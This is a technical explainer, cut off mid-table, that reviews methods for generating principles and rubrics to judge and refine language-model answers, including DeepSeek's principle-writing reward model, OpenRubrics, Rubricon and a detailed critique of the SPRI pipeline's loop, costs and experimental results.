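Liu and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek wanted a *reward model*, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. For maths and code, a fixed rule can often check whether an answer is right. General requests have no such rule, and the researchers hoped that principles could take its place.

They first tested whether principles help a judge with no special training. On difficult pairs of chat answers, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 per cent of the time without principles and 75.9 per cent with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to a correct verdict, it scored 77.8 per cent. For Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, the three figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 per cent. The filtered scores are probably too high, because filtering required the correct verdicts, which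 seem to have come from the test itself. Still, the results suggest that good principles help a judge and that prompting alone doesn't reliably produce them.

Nobody can filter this way on new requests, where the right verdict is unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped treating principles as something to prepare beforehand and made them part of the judge's output. The judge reads a request *x* and one or more answers *y*, writes principles *p*, and then writes a critique *C* that includes a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The probability of the whole output is

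P(*p*, *C* | *x*, *y*) = P(*p* | *x*, *y*) · P(*C* | *x*, *y*, *p*)

One model produces both parts, so training that rewards a correct verdict also changes how the model writes principles. Training has two stages:

1. In *rejective fine-tuning*, the judge scores sets of answers several times, and the researchers already know which answer in each set is best. They discard the judgments that got it wrong, along with any set that the judge got right every time, since it was too easy. On some sets the judge rarely succeeds, so they also collect judgments made with the best answer named in the prompt. Some of those judgments reach the right verdict with a critique that skips the reasoning.
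2. In *reinforcement learning*, the judge writes new judgments. It earns +1 if the best answer gets a higher score than every other answer, and −1 if it doesn't. When there is only one answer, the score has to match the known one.

A tie therefore counts as a failure. If the judge writes principles so easy that every answer gets a 10, it earns −1, so training discourages such principles without anyone having to define what makes a principle easy. But the reward depends only on the scores, so a judgment with irrelevant principles still earns +1 if it happens to pick the right answer.

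A single judgment can still be wrong, so the judge can score the same answers up to 32 times, with the answers in a different order each time. Each run has its own principles, and each answer's scores are added up. After 32 runs, the total lies between 32 and 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a scale of 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues also trained a "meta reward model" to predict which judgments are correct, so that only the half it rates highest count.

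Across four sets of benchmark results, the finished 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9 with one judgment, 71.0 with 32 judgments, and 72.8 when the meta reward model was used with the 32 judgments. GPT-4o averaged 71.3. Without principle writing, the judge's single-judgment average fell to 67.5. On questions with a verifiable answer, the full judge scored 59.8, while a conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 66.7. The team built both from the same starting model.

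These benchmarks measure whether a judge picks the best answer, not whether its critique helps improve one. The judge also needs to see an answer before it writes principles, so its principles can't guide the first draft. In a pipeline like SPRI, the judge would fit best as the critic in the second stage, where it could score the draft against principles that the base model didn't write.

### A separate rubric writer

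If a separate rubric writer writes the principles, the base model no longer sets the criteria for its own work, but someone still has to decide which criteria are good.

OpenRubrics, by Liu and colleagues (not the DeepSeek team), keeps only rubrics that lead to the right verdict. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is already labelled as better. A general model reads the request, both answers and the label, and writes a rubric, a set of criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are *hard rules* stated in the request, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair by its rubric, and the pair goes into the training data only if the verdict matches the label. One 8-billion-parameter model learns from these rubrics to write a rubric from the request alone, and another learns to judge by it.

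This checks the rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion can pass if another one is decisive. The model was also shown which answer had won before it wrote the criteria, so it may have described accidental features of that answer. Even so, the trained pair of models averaged 70.1 across judging benchmarks. The best comparable model of similar size averaged 61.7, and the same 8-billion-parameter model without the training averaged 57.7 when it filled both roles.

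Liu and colleagues also tested a judge with a rubric from another company's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 when it judged answers directly and 71.3 when GPT-4.1 mini supplied the rubric. The largest gain was on following precise instructions, from 13.2 to 42.5, but the score on ordinary chat fell from 89.6 to 79.6. They don't report how Gemini did with its own rubrics, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from having a separate model write the rubric or simply from having one.

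CriticGen uses agreement between models to filter some of its training data. GPT-5 writes a rubric for a question and a particular answer to it, then scores the answer by each criterion, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same answer, and Du and colleagues keep the example only if the scores agree. This filter applies only to the examples that train the second model to score and rewrite. The rubrics that train the generator seem to come from GPT-5 with little more than a check for repetition. Agreement also does little to remove easy criteria, since three models will readily agree on a criterion that every answer meets.

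Human raters compared CriticGen's tailored rubrics with a fixed nine-item checklist on 240 questions and answers, mostly about maths and reasoning. They rated the rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and the checklist 3.33. The gap was smaller for coverage of the likely faults, where the rubrics scored 4.24 and the checklist 4.03.

Rubricon tests each criterion directly. Tkachenko and colleagues collect five answers to the request from a strong model and three from a weak one. A verifier model then decides three times whether each answer passes the criterion. The measure is the *strong–weak edge*:

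edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

If the checkable Arizona principle passes in 12 of the 15 verdicts on the strong model's answers and in 3 of the 9 on the weak model's, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. If "fair and respectful" passes every time, its edge is 0. A criterion such as "uses no more than fifty words" might have a negative edge, because the weak model writes shorter answers.

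The full process has three stages. First, a model drafts five rubrics, and Rubricon picks the one with the highest average edge. Next, it adds criteria that the chosen draft lacks. These come from the other drafts, from requirements in the request that the rubric doesn't cover, and from two kinds of probe. In one, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss, and a reviewer that can't see the rubric lists the answer's faults. In the other, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need. SPRI's first check is missing something close to this second probe.

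The last stage removes bad criteria. Rubricon drops any criterion with an edge below −0.10, using pass rates to filter out criteria that favour worse answers. "Fair and respectful", with an edge of 0, would survive that test, so Rubricon also has a model flag criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. Finding these empty criteria therefore still depends partly on a model's judgement.

Tkachenko and colleagues report that answer rankings based on Rubricon's rubrics matched those based on expert-written rubrics 9 per cent more closely than did rankings from the best of the alternatives, which included OpenRubrics. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Rubricon's rubrics also scored 4.5 per cent higher on a medical benchmark than one trained with rubrics from the strongest rival method.

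The edge is reliable only if the stronger model's answers are better. If that model tends to pad its answers with caveats, for example, a criterion that rewards caveats will have a positive edge. The method also requires many verdicts. With 20 criteria per draft, testing the five drafts takes 2,400 verdicts for a single request, before any additions. That is hard to justify for live requests, but it may be worth it for a training set or a benchmark that a team will reuse.

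A team that already runs something like SPRI can do a version of this test with far fewer resources. It can take a few hundred sets of principles that the critic has accepted, then have the base model and a clearly weaker model answer the same requests without seeing the principles. If the critic gives a 4 to both models' answers about equally often, the principles are probably too easy. Showing the principles to the base model would give it an unfair advantage.

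### Finding ambiguous rules

A principle can also fail because two careful readers understand it differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco looked for such principles by giving the same rules to models from several vendors. The company's rules define categories of harmful conversation, such as harassment and hate speech. Each category has its own constitution, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

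The models label the same conversations using the same constitution. Where they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution, identifies what is unclear and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects it, and the models label the conversations again to check that the correction worked and caused no other problems. The aim is to find where the constitution is unclear, so the models' majority vote doesn't matter. The models come from several vendors because those from one family may agree on an ambiguous rule only because they interpret it the same way.

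Berlin and Swanda tested the finished constitutions in three categories, on real ChatGPT conversations that they hadn't used for the corrections. With a one-paragraph definition, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per thousand, depending on the models and the category. With the full constitution, the more capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 per thousand, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Much of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target or hostility towards the AI.

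GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models in the test, still disagreed about ten times as often as the more capable models. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Safeguard 20B, a small model designed to apply a written policy, mostly matched the more capable ones. More detailed principles may not make a small general-purpose critic's scores more consistent.

People can't practically review every correction when the pipeline writes new principles for each request, but they can review the seed examples and the critic's scoring guide, which affect every request. A team could have critics from three vendors score the same few hundred drafts and look at where their scores differ most. This won't find principles that are too easy to satisfy, because the critics would probably all rate a polite answer about Arizona as fair and respectful, so the team also needs to check whether weak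 answers pass.

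## Running the two-stage loop

SPRI drafts, critiques and revises the principles, then does the same for the response. A draft passes with a score of 4 or 5, and each stage allows at most four revisions. Zhan and colleagues ran this loop with several base models and a single critic, Prometheus 2.

### The procedure

The loop needs six prompts, four for the base model and two for the critic.

| Prompt | Goes to | Text supplied with it | Main instruction |
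|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Base model | Request, seed examples | Write high-level principles for the response |
| P₂ | Critic | Request, principles | Criticise the principles and score their usefulness |
| P₃ | Base model | Request, principles, critique | Refine the principles using the feedback |
| P₄ | Base model | Request, principles | Answer the request, keeping closely to the principles |
| P₅ | Critic | Request, principles, response | Criticise the response and score how well it follows the principles |
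| P₆ | Base model | Request, response, critique | Refine the response using the feedback |

Each prompt also limits the model's output to 128 words. These are the versions for generating training data, and the wording differs slightly for the other tasks that Zhan and colleagues tested.

In the formulas below, M is the base model, C is the critic, T is the request and S is the set of seed examples. The sign ⊕ means joining pieces of text into one input. The first stage produces principles K and critiques F:

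K₀ = M(T ⊕ P₁ ⊕ S)

Fᵢ = C(P₂ ⊕ T ⊕ Kᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = M(P₃ ⊕ T ⊕ Kᵢ ⊕ Fᵢ)

The base model writes K₀ and the critic returns F₀, which includes a score. If the score is 4 or 5, K₀ becomes the final set of principles, K. Otherwise the base model writes K₁, the critic scores it, and so on. If K₃ also scores below 4, the base model writes K₄ and the stage ends.

The second stage does the same with responses R and critiques G, using the final principles K throughout:

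R₀ = M(T ⊕ P₄ ⊕ K)

Gᵢ = C(P₅ ⊕ T ⊕ K ⊕ Rᵢ)

Rᵢ₊₁ = M(P₆ ⊕ T ⊕ Rᵢ ⊕ Gᵢ)

For anyone rebuilding this, the paper's pseudocode is a better guide to the stopping rule than the main text. The main text says the second stage continues if the score is below 4 *or* the round limit hasn't been reached, which would mean revising good answers until the rounds ran out. In the pseudocode, a score of 4 ends either stage.

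The critic uses a different scale in each stage:

| Score | Usefulness of the principles | Adherence of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant to the question | None |
| 2 | Some relevance, but vague, shallow or hard to apply | Minimal |
| 3 | A moderate level of guidance | Moderate |
| 4 | Clear, relevant and solid guidance, with minor improvements possible | Good, with minor improvements possible |
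| 5 | Comprehensive, detailed and applicable to many similar questions | High |

The adherence scale is defined almost entirely by words of degree. It doesn't specify how to score a response that follows four principles perfectly and ignores the fifth, so one critic could reasonably give it a 3 and another a 4, and only the 3 would lead to a revision.

The critic writes its feedback before its score, so the score can draw on the reasons in the feedback. A program then has to extract the score from the end of the text. The pseudocode doesn't handle a critique that lacks a score, so a reimplementation needs a step for that case, such as calling the critic again.

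Between calls, the pseudocode "resets" the models, so each call starts with only the text listed in the formulas. The base model doesn't receive its earlier drafts or their critiques, and the critic doesn't receive its earlier scores. This keeps the inputs short and prevents the critic from repeating its last verdict. But the critic can't check whether the base model addressed its previous critique. It might ask for more detail in one round and more brevity in the next, and neither model would have a record of the contradiction. Self-Refine, by contrast, keeps the full history.

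The pseudocode resets both models after every revision in the first stage, but in the second stage it resets only the base model, once, after the first draft. This is probably an oversight, because the formulas for both stages include only the latest draft and critique. Following the pseudocode literally would let the critic's old scores influence its new judgements.

### One request through both stages

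The following request, texts and scores are invented for illustration. A user asks, "How do I tell my sister that I can't come to her wedding?" The pipeline makes eight calls:

1. The base model writes its first principles: "Be kind and honest, and respect everyone's feelings."
2. The critic gives them a 2. They are relevant, it explains, but too vague to help anyone decide how or when to break the news.
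3. The base model revises them: "Advise telling her soon, by phone or in person. Give one honest reason, not a list of excuses. Suggest another way to celebrate together."
4. The critic gives the new version a 4 and remarks that it could also cover what to do if the sister is upset. The first stage ends.
5. The base model answers the request. It recommends a handwritten letter that gives one reason and offers to take the couple to dinner after the honeymoon.
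6. The critic gives the answer a 3, because the principles call for a phone call or a conversation in person.
7. The base model replaces the letter with a phone call and keeps the rest.
8. The critic gives the revised answer a 4, and the pipeline returns it.

The final answer is decent, but it doesn't advise the user to call soon, although the principles require it. It also lacks advice on what to do if the sister is upset. The critique in step 4 included a suggestion to add this, but SPRI uses a critique only when the score is too low, so it didn't use this one.

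### Faults that the loop can miss

The advice to call soon is missing because P₆, the prompt for revising a response, includes the request, the response and the critique, but not the principles. At that point, the base model gets information about the principles only through the critique, and in step 6 the critic left out the timing.

A revision can also break a principle that the draft followed. If the base model had treated a phone call as needing more explanation in step 7, it might have added two more excuses, because it no longer had access to the principle against them. The next critique might catch this, but fixing it would take another round.

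Including the principles in P₆ would make them available to the reviser. It would add at most 128 words of input per revision and no extra calls. The reviser in *Beyond Preferences* does not receive the principle either, so the same change would be worth testing there.

P₆ also includes an instruction that the new response should not deviate from the original. This protects the good parts of a draft that needs only a small repair. But if the draft takes the wrong approach, the base model can't both follow the critique and stay close to the original. A team could drop the instruction when the score is 1 or 2 and keep it for a 3.

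Another weakness is that when a stage reaches its limit of four revisions, the pipeline returns the last one without scoring it. If the first draft and first three revisions score 2, 3, 3 and 2, the pipeline discards the two texts that scored 3 and returns the fourth revision. That revision may be better than those two, but there is no score to show it.

The pseudocode returns the final principles and response without their scores, so someone building a training set from the output can't separate the answers that passed from those that ran out of rounds. Saving the scores takes no extra calls, and scoring the last revision takes one more in each stage that reaches the limit. The pipeline can then return the highest-scoring draft. Choosing by score risks favouring drafts that the critic overrates, as happened with Xu and colleagues' translations. The effect should be smaller with five drafts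 than with their 32, but for training data it may be safer to discard requests that never pass.

It is more serious for principles to never pass than for responses, because after four failed rounds the base model's last attempt at the principles goes into the second stage unscored. The critic then enforces those principles as if they had passed.

Principles that pass can also be wrong for the request. One published example of SPRI's output uses the question "What are the most common questions about the American Revolution?" The dataset's reference answer lists such questions, including what caused the war, who the key figures were and how long it lasted. SPRI's principles instead covered how to answer questions about the Revolution, and called for historical accuracy, context and the perspectives of several groups, including Native Americans.

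The final response follows these principles closely. One of its "common questions" is how the ideals of liberty and democracy fitted with a colonial life "marked by slavery, displacement, and inequality". That question is unlikely to be among the most common, though a history teacher might well set it. The mistake happened in the first stage, and the design of the second stage preserved it. P₅ includes an instruction to judge "strictly based on the given score rubric, rather than evaluating in general", and the rubric concerns only adherence to the principles. A critic that noticed the misreading could not have lowered the score without disregarding its instructions.

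A principle can also require something the base model can't provide. In a slide presentation of SPRI, Zhan and colleagues use a request from someone whose doctor has warned of a high risk of heart disease. The principles prioritise personalised guidance over generic advice and call for considering the person's medical history and lifestyle, neither of which appears in the request. The response sensibly advises sharing that information with the doctor and lists standard measures such as exercising and quitting smoking, but it isn't personalised. A strict critic could reject every version for four rounds, while a lenient one would accept the first.

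SPRI has no route from the second stage back to the first. A team could add one by letting the critic send the principles back for revision when a response follows them but doesn't answer the request. Each return would require at least four more calls, to revise the principles, score them, write a new response and score that. The team would also need to limit the number of returns, or the loop could run indefinitely.

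### What a request costs

A request takes at least four calls across both models, because each of the two stages needs a draft and a critique. Each of the first three revisions in a stage adds two calls, one to write it and one to score it. The fourth adds only one, because the critic never scores it. A stage that uses all four revisions takes nine calls, so a request takes at most 18.

The calls must run in sequence because each uses the output of the one before. If every output reaches the 128-word limit, the models generate 512 words in the best case and 2,304 in the worst to deliver a 128-word answer. A team building a dataset can offset the delay by processing many requests at once, but it still pays for every call. For the 60,000 training requests that Zhan and colleagues took from two public datasets, the loop would require between 240,000 and 1.08 million calls, compared with 60,000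 for answering directly.

Zhan and colleagues report the average number of "model calls" for two of their tasks but don't define the term. It could include calls to both models or only to the base model, which is called at least twice per request and once more for each revision. The table shows what each interpretation implies for the emotional-support task, where SPRI had one expert-written seed example. The column for both models assumes that few requests reached a fourth revision.

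| Base model | Reported calls | Revisions per request, if both models count | Revisions per request, if only the base model counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If there were 0.15 revisions per request, the task's 30 requests led to only four or five revisions in total. The critic would then have accepted nearly everything Llama 3.1 70B wrote at the first attempt, and revision could have done little to improve the results. If the reported figure counts only the base model's calls, the critic sent most drafts back, and the true number of calls was roughly twice that figure, at about 9 to 12 per request.

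The first interpretation seems more likely. Zhan and colleagues report 24 averages across the two tasks, with different base models and seed examples, and none is below 4.3, which fits a count that starts at four. If the count started at two, at least one combination of model and task would probably have averaged about 3. This isn't proof, so a team estimating its budget should run the public code on a few dozen requests and log each model's calls separately.

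### Changing the settings

**The score threshold.** A higher threshold makes the critic reject more drafts, which raises the cost and sends more unscored text through. A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the critic rejects the same share *q* of texts in every round of both stages. Then

average calls per request = 2 + 2(1 + *q*)(1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³)

and the share of stages that end with an unscored revision is *q*⁴. If the critic rejects 20 per cent of texts, a request takes 5.0 calls on average, and only about 0.2 per cent of stages run out of rounds. At 70 per cent, a request takes 10.6 calls, and 24 per cent of stages run out. Real rejection rates would vary from round to round, since some requests are harder than others and revisions should help at least a little.

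A threshold of 5 is riskier for principles than for responses, because the base model may only be able to reach it by making the principles less specific to the request. Requiring a 5 for a response's adherence has no such side effect. SPRI uses one threshold for both stages, but a team could keep 4 for the principles and try 5 for the responses. Lowering the threshold to 3 reduces the number of calls but accepts text that the critic rates as only moderately good.

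Changing the threshold doesn't help if the critic rates every draft as good enough. Zhan and colleagues had models write scoring rubrics and refine their own work, and found that the models tended to rate it as good enough every time. They dropped the stopping rule from that comparison and ran a fixed six rounds. Before adjusting the threshold, a team should check the scores for a few hundred first drafts. If nearly all of them are 4 or above, the loop is producing critiques that it almost never uses.

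**The iteration limit.** With a limit of *n* revisions per stage, the loop makes at most 4*n* + 2 calls, which is 6 for one revision, 10 for two and 18 for SPRI's four. Extra rounds allow more improvement on difficult requests, but they also give bad drafts more chances to pass by luck. Zhan and colleagues ran the models with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same text can get different scores on different calls. If a poor set of principles has a 20 per cent chance of getting a 4 each time it is scored, and revising doesn't improve it, the chance that it passes within four scorings is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent.

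A limit of two revisions is a reasonable place to start, because the first revision produced most of the improvement in Constitutional AI. The team can check the saved scores and leave out the third and fourth revisions if they rarely score higher than the second.

The seed examples add almost no computation, because they appear only in P₁. The base model isn't given them when it revises the principles, so their influence may fade over several rounds. Most of the work is in writing them. Zhan and colleagues used one principle written by psychologists for emotional support, and three human-written examples per type of skill under test for scoring rubrics. Removing the seeds lowered the results by about 4 per cent for emotional support and 13 per cent for scoring rubrics.

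Relevant seeds also slightly reduced the number of calls on the rubric task, where requests averaged 4.6 to 4.9 calls with the human-written examples and 4.9 to 5.3 with no seeds. Six general-purpose seeds did not reduce calls, with averages of 5.0 to 5.5. Seeds had no consistent effect on the emotional support task. One expert seed reduced the average from 5.3 to 4.5 for GPT-4o-mini but raised it from 5.5 to 6.0 for Llama 3 8B.

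Seeds can also bias the principles towards their own subjects. The six general-purpose examples that Zhan and colleagues used to generate training data cover topics such as disability, gender roles and greeting a client from Saudi Arabia. When a user asked whether the body weakens without exercise, the principles included a warning against "ableist or ageist stereotypes". The first sentence of the response answered yes, and much of the rest was about disability, ageing and the need "to avoid perpetuating harmful stereotypes". The example principle in P₁, which concerns discrimination, may have contributed. A team should therefore choose seeds that resemble its own requests, including some ordinary ones that need no warning about prejudice.

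When SPRI generates training data, its prompts set a limit of 128 words, and the software stops generation at 256 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The word limit discourages padding and keeps the cost of each call predictable, but it rules out requests that need a long answer. The models may also sometimes exceed it. SPRI's published principles for the person with constant sadness are about 165 words long, although the prompts for that task may have allowed more.

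The token limit can cut off the base model's output mid-sentence and can leave the critic's output without a score, since the score comes last. Putting the score first would prevent the missing score, but the critic would then have to generate it before writing out its reasons.

If a team can allow longer output from only one model, it should probably choose the critic. In 128 words, the critic can describe only one or two faults properly. The base model isn't given the principles when it revises its response, so the critique is its only source of information about which ones it missed.

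## What the SPRI experiments found

Zhan and colleagues tested SPRI on three tasks: replying to people in distress, writing rubrics for grading other models' answers, and producing fine-tuning data. The critic was Prometheus 2 8x7B in all three. SPRI beat most of the alternatives, but on the first two tasks most of its lead came from human-written seed examples, and none of the experiments shows how much the critic contributed.

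### Emotional support

The first experiment used 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. The base model had to help each writer see their situation differently, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. For an earlier study, psychologists had written a principle for each of six aspects of how people see their situation. The principle on responsibility, for example, is to reassure people who blame themselves too much and to kindly prompt people who have behaved badly to consider their own part.

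GPT-4, the outside judge, scored each reply from 1 to 10 for *alignment*, meaning how well it followed the psychologists' principles, and from 1 to 5 for empathy. *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems* (Zhan, 2026), the doctoral project that SPRI belongs to, describes how four psychologists rated the replies in the earlier study. GPT-4's scores had correlated strongly with theirs, so the researchers used GPT-4 alone to score SPRI's replies.

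The plain prompt only told the model to help the narrator reappraise the situation. The baseline that Zhan and colleagues call self-refine added one fixed instruction, repeated six times, to revise the reply so that it did this better. This baseline is much weaker than the original Self-Refine, in which the model writes specific feedback on each draft. The table shows the average alignment scores.

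| Base model | Plain prompt | Self-refine | SPRI, no seed | SPRI, expert seed | Expert principles, six calls | Expert principles, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 8.00 | 8.67 | 8.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.77 | 7.50 | 7.77 | 8.17 | 8.53 | 8.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.10 | 7.20 | 7.73 | 7.90 | 8.33 | 8.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 | 6.60 | 7.60 | 8.03 | 8.17 | 8.57 |

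With one expert-written seed, SPRI beat the plain prompt for all four models, by 6.1 per cent on average. The gains were statistically significant for every model except GPT-4o-mini, which gained 0.10.

The seed is a problem because it was one of the psychologists' own principles, and GPT-4 scored alignment against those principles. The seed therefore gave the base model an example of the scoring criteria, which the plain prompt didn't. Without the seed, GPT-4o-mini did significantly worse than with the plain prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B did equally well. The average gain fell to 1.7 per cent, and it would have been slightly negative without Llama 3 8B. Replacing the expert seed with six general-purpose ones gave almost the same scores as using no seed.

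The empathy scores are better evidence for SPRI, because GPT-4 didn't score empathy against the psychologists' principles. Even with no seed, SPRI beat the plain prompt for every model, with scores of 4.73, 4.73, 4.30 and 4.67 against 4.50, 4.43, 3.90 and 4.50. At least one of these gains, GPT-4o-mini's, wasn't significant. With the expert seed, SPRI also beat the six-call version of the expert principles for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

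SPRI's principles often call for validating the person's feelings, so its replies may get high empathy scores simply because they contain more of the phrases that GPT-4 counts as empathic. Scores for single replies also don't measure repetition across a conversation. In later work on longer conversations, Zhan found that language models repeat the same supportive moves from turn to turn at nearly twice the rate that people do.

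On average, SPRI's alignment score was 0.45 above the plain prompt's and 0.40 below that of the six-call version of the expert principles, so it closed about half the gap. These scores don't support Zhan and colleagues' claim in the abstract that SPRI's principles lead to "on-par performance as expert-crafted ones", or their statement in a summary for general readers that SPRI "performs as well as expert-written rules".

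The earlier study had used the expert principles in two ways, either in a single model call or to refine the reply over six calls. Zhan and colleagues say their main results include the better of the two, but they report the six-call figures. The six-call version was better on empathy for three of the four models and worse on alignment for all four. The gap is wider against the single-call scores, and SPRI closed only about two-fifths of it while averaging more than four calls per reply. A team that already has good expert principles for its task should try putting them straight into the prompt before building a refinement loop.

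### Rubrics for marking answers

The second experiment used BiGGen Bench, a benchmark in which each task has its own human-written rubric. Zhan and colleagues took 695 tasks covering eight abilities, such as reasoning, planning and safety, with 2,780 answers that people had already rated. A model used SPRI to write a rubric for each task and then scored the answers against it. The researchers compared its scores with the human ratings using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

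Each task also comes with a reference answer, but the researchers left these out because they had found that a model given one often ignored the rubric and graded against the reference instead. Omitting them makes the experiment a cleaner test of the rubrics, but better rubrics may matter less to a team that has good reference answers.

The alternatives included a plain request to rate the answer from 1 to 5 and two general rubrics from earlier work. The MT-Bench rubric covers broad qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the FLASK rubric has criteria for areas such as logic, factuality and harmlessness.

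| Marking method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| FLASK rubric | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| MT-Bench rubric | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| SPRI, no seeds | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| SPRI, human-written seeds | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
| Human-written rubrics | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

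SPRI clearly helped the two stronger models but not Mixtral, which did better with the plain prompt. Zhan and colleagues report an average gain of 12.1 per cent over the MT-Bench rubric, the best general method on average. For Mixtral and Prometheus 2, however, the plain prompt was better than that rubric. SPRI's average gain over each model's best general method is 7.1 per cent.

SPRI scored an average of 0.04 better than the MT-Bench rubric but still fell 0.07 short of the human-written rubrics, so it closed less than half of the gap between the two. The SPRI paper calls the remaining gap relatively small.

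The seeds, which were human-written rubrics from the benchmark, mattered even more here than in the first experiment. Without them, SPRI didn't beat the best general method for any of the four models. The human raters had scored the answers using the benchmark's rubrics, so the seeds gave SPRI the format of those rubrics and some of the standards behind the ratings. Prometheus 2 was an exception, scoring 0.336 with six unrelated seeds, slightly more than with the relevant ones.

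SPRI helped mostly with certain abilities. With it, GPT-4o-mini's correlation rose from 0.112 to 0.385 on safety, and from 0.361 to 0.506 on grounding (keeping to the material in the prompt). On planning it stayed at 0.62, already close to the 0.641 it reached with human-written rubrics. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. One explanation is that a model can recognise a decent plan without much guidance, while a safety rating depends on a standard that isn't stated in the request. If so, a team should test generated rubrics first on the tasks where the ratings from its plain prompt agree least with human ratings.

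One of the grounding tasks shows what a generated rubric can miss. The prompt asks for an English translation of a French sentence ordering an espresso, but its examples pair French sentences with German translations. The human-written rubric tests whether the model follows the instruction or the examples. Accurate English gets a 5, accurate German gets a 1, and an answer that discusses the conflict without settling it gets a 3. The rubric that GPT-4o-mini wrote through SPRI covers only the accuracy and grammar of the English. It gives its lowest score to a translation that loses the original meaning entirely, a description that doesn't fit an accurate German translation. GPT-4o-mini missed that the task was testing the conflict between the instruction and the examples, and the critic's feedback didn't correct this.

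### Fine-tuning

In the third experiment, the base model, Llama 3 70B, answered 10,000 requests from Dolly, a dataset with manually curated answers, and 50,000 from MixInstruct, whose answers come mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned six smaller models on Llama 3 70B's answers: the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

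The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The researchers expected SPRI to do well because the principles it generates often call for looking at both sides of a claim.

This experiment compared seven sets of training answers for each dataset. One was the dataset's own answers, and another was Llama 3 70B's answers without any refinement loop. The self-refine set was a fairer comparison than in the first two experiments, because Llama 3 70B wrote real feedback on its own drafts and used the same score threshold and round limit as SPRI. The table gives TruthfulQA scores in per cent for some of the sets.

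| Fine-tuned model | Before | Direct, Dolly | Self-refine, Dolly | SPRI, Dolly | Self-refine, MixInstruct | SPRI, MixInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 47.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 66.1 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
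| Gemma 2 9B | 45.4 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.5 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 59.8 |

SPRI's answers produced the best score of the seven sets in all twelve comparisons. They beat self-refine by 0.7 to 5.2 points, with an average of 2.6. This is the strongest result in the paper, but the twelve wins aren't fully independent because all six models trained on the same two sets of SPRI answers. The researchers report no significance tests for these scores.

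Zhan and colleagues report that SPRI raised the pretrained-only models' scores by 24.76 per cent on average, or about 11 percentage points. Training on Llama 3 70B's direct answers raised them by about 7 points. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from copying a larger model and did not require principles or a critic.

SPRI fine-tuning lowered the model's score in three of the twelve cases, although the paper states that SPRI "consistently outperforms the off-the-shelf model", meaning the model before this fine-tuning. Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 66.1 per cent to 56.4 in one case and 58.0 in another, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct dropped slightly when it trained on the MixInstruct requests. The pretrained-only models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all improved.

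The other training sets harmed Mistral 7B Instruct even more, so SPRI's answers probably weren't the cause. More likely, training on another model's short answers undid some of the developer's earlier work. A team in the same position should include the original model in its comparisons, because a dataset can beat all the others and still leave the model worse than it was before training.

Results on five other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, were mixed. Training on SPRI data gave the best average across all six benchmarks for five of the six models. The exception was the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 47.6 with self-refine and 46.8 with SPRI. The one bad drop was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 30.7 to 24.7 per cent with SPRI, no better than guessing, but stayed above 30 with self-refine.

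None of these benchmarks uses a person or a judge model to assess open-ended answers from the fine-tuned models. The pipeline generated principles for requests about pho and life in Arizona, but the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the models better at answering such requests.

### What the critic contributed

SPRI differs from competing methods in two ways at once. The next table lists what the base model was given in each main condition.

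| Condition | Principles | Feedback on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt or direct answer | None | None |
| Self-refine, emotional support and rubrics | None | None, only repeated prompting |
| Self-refine, fine-tuning | None | From the base model |
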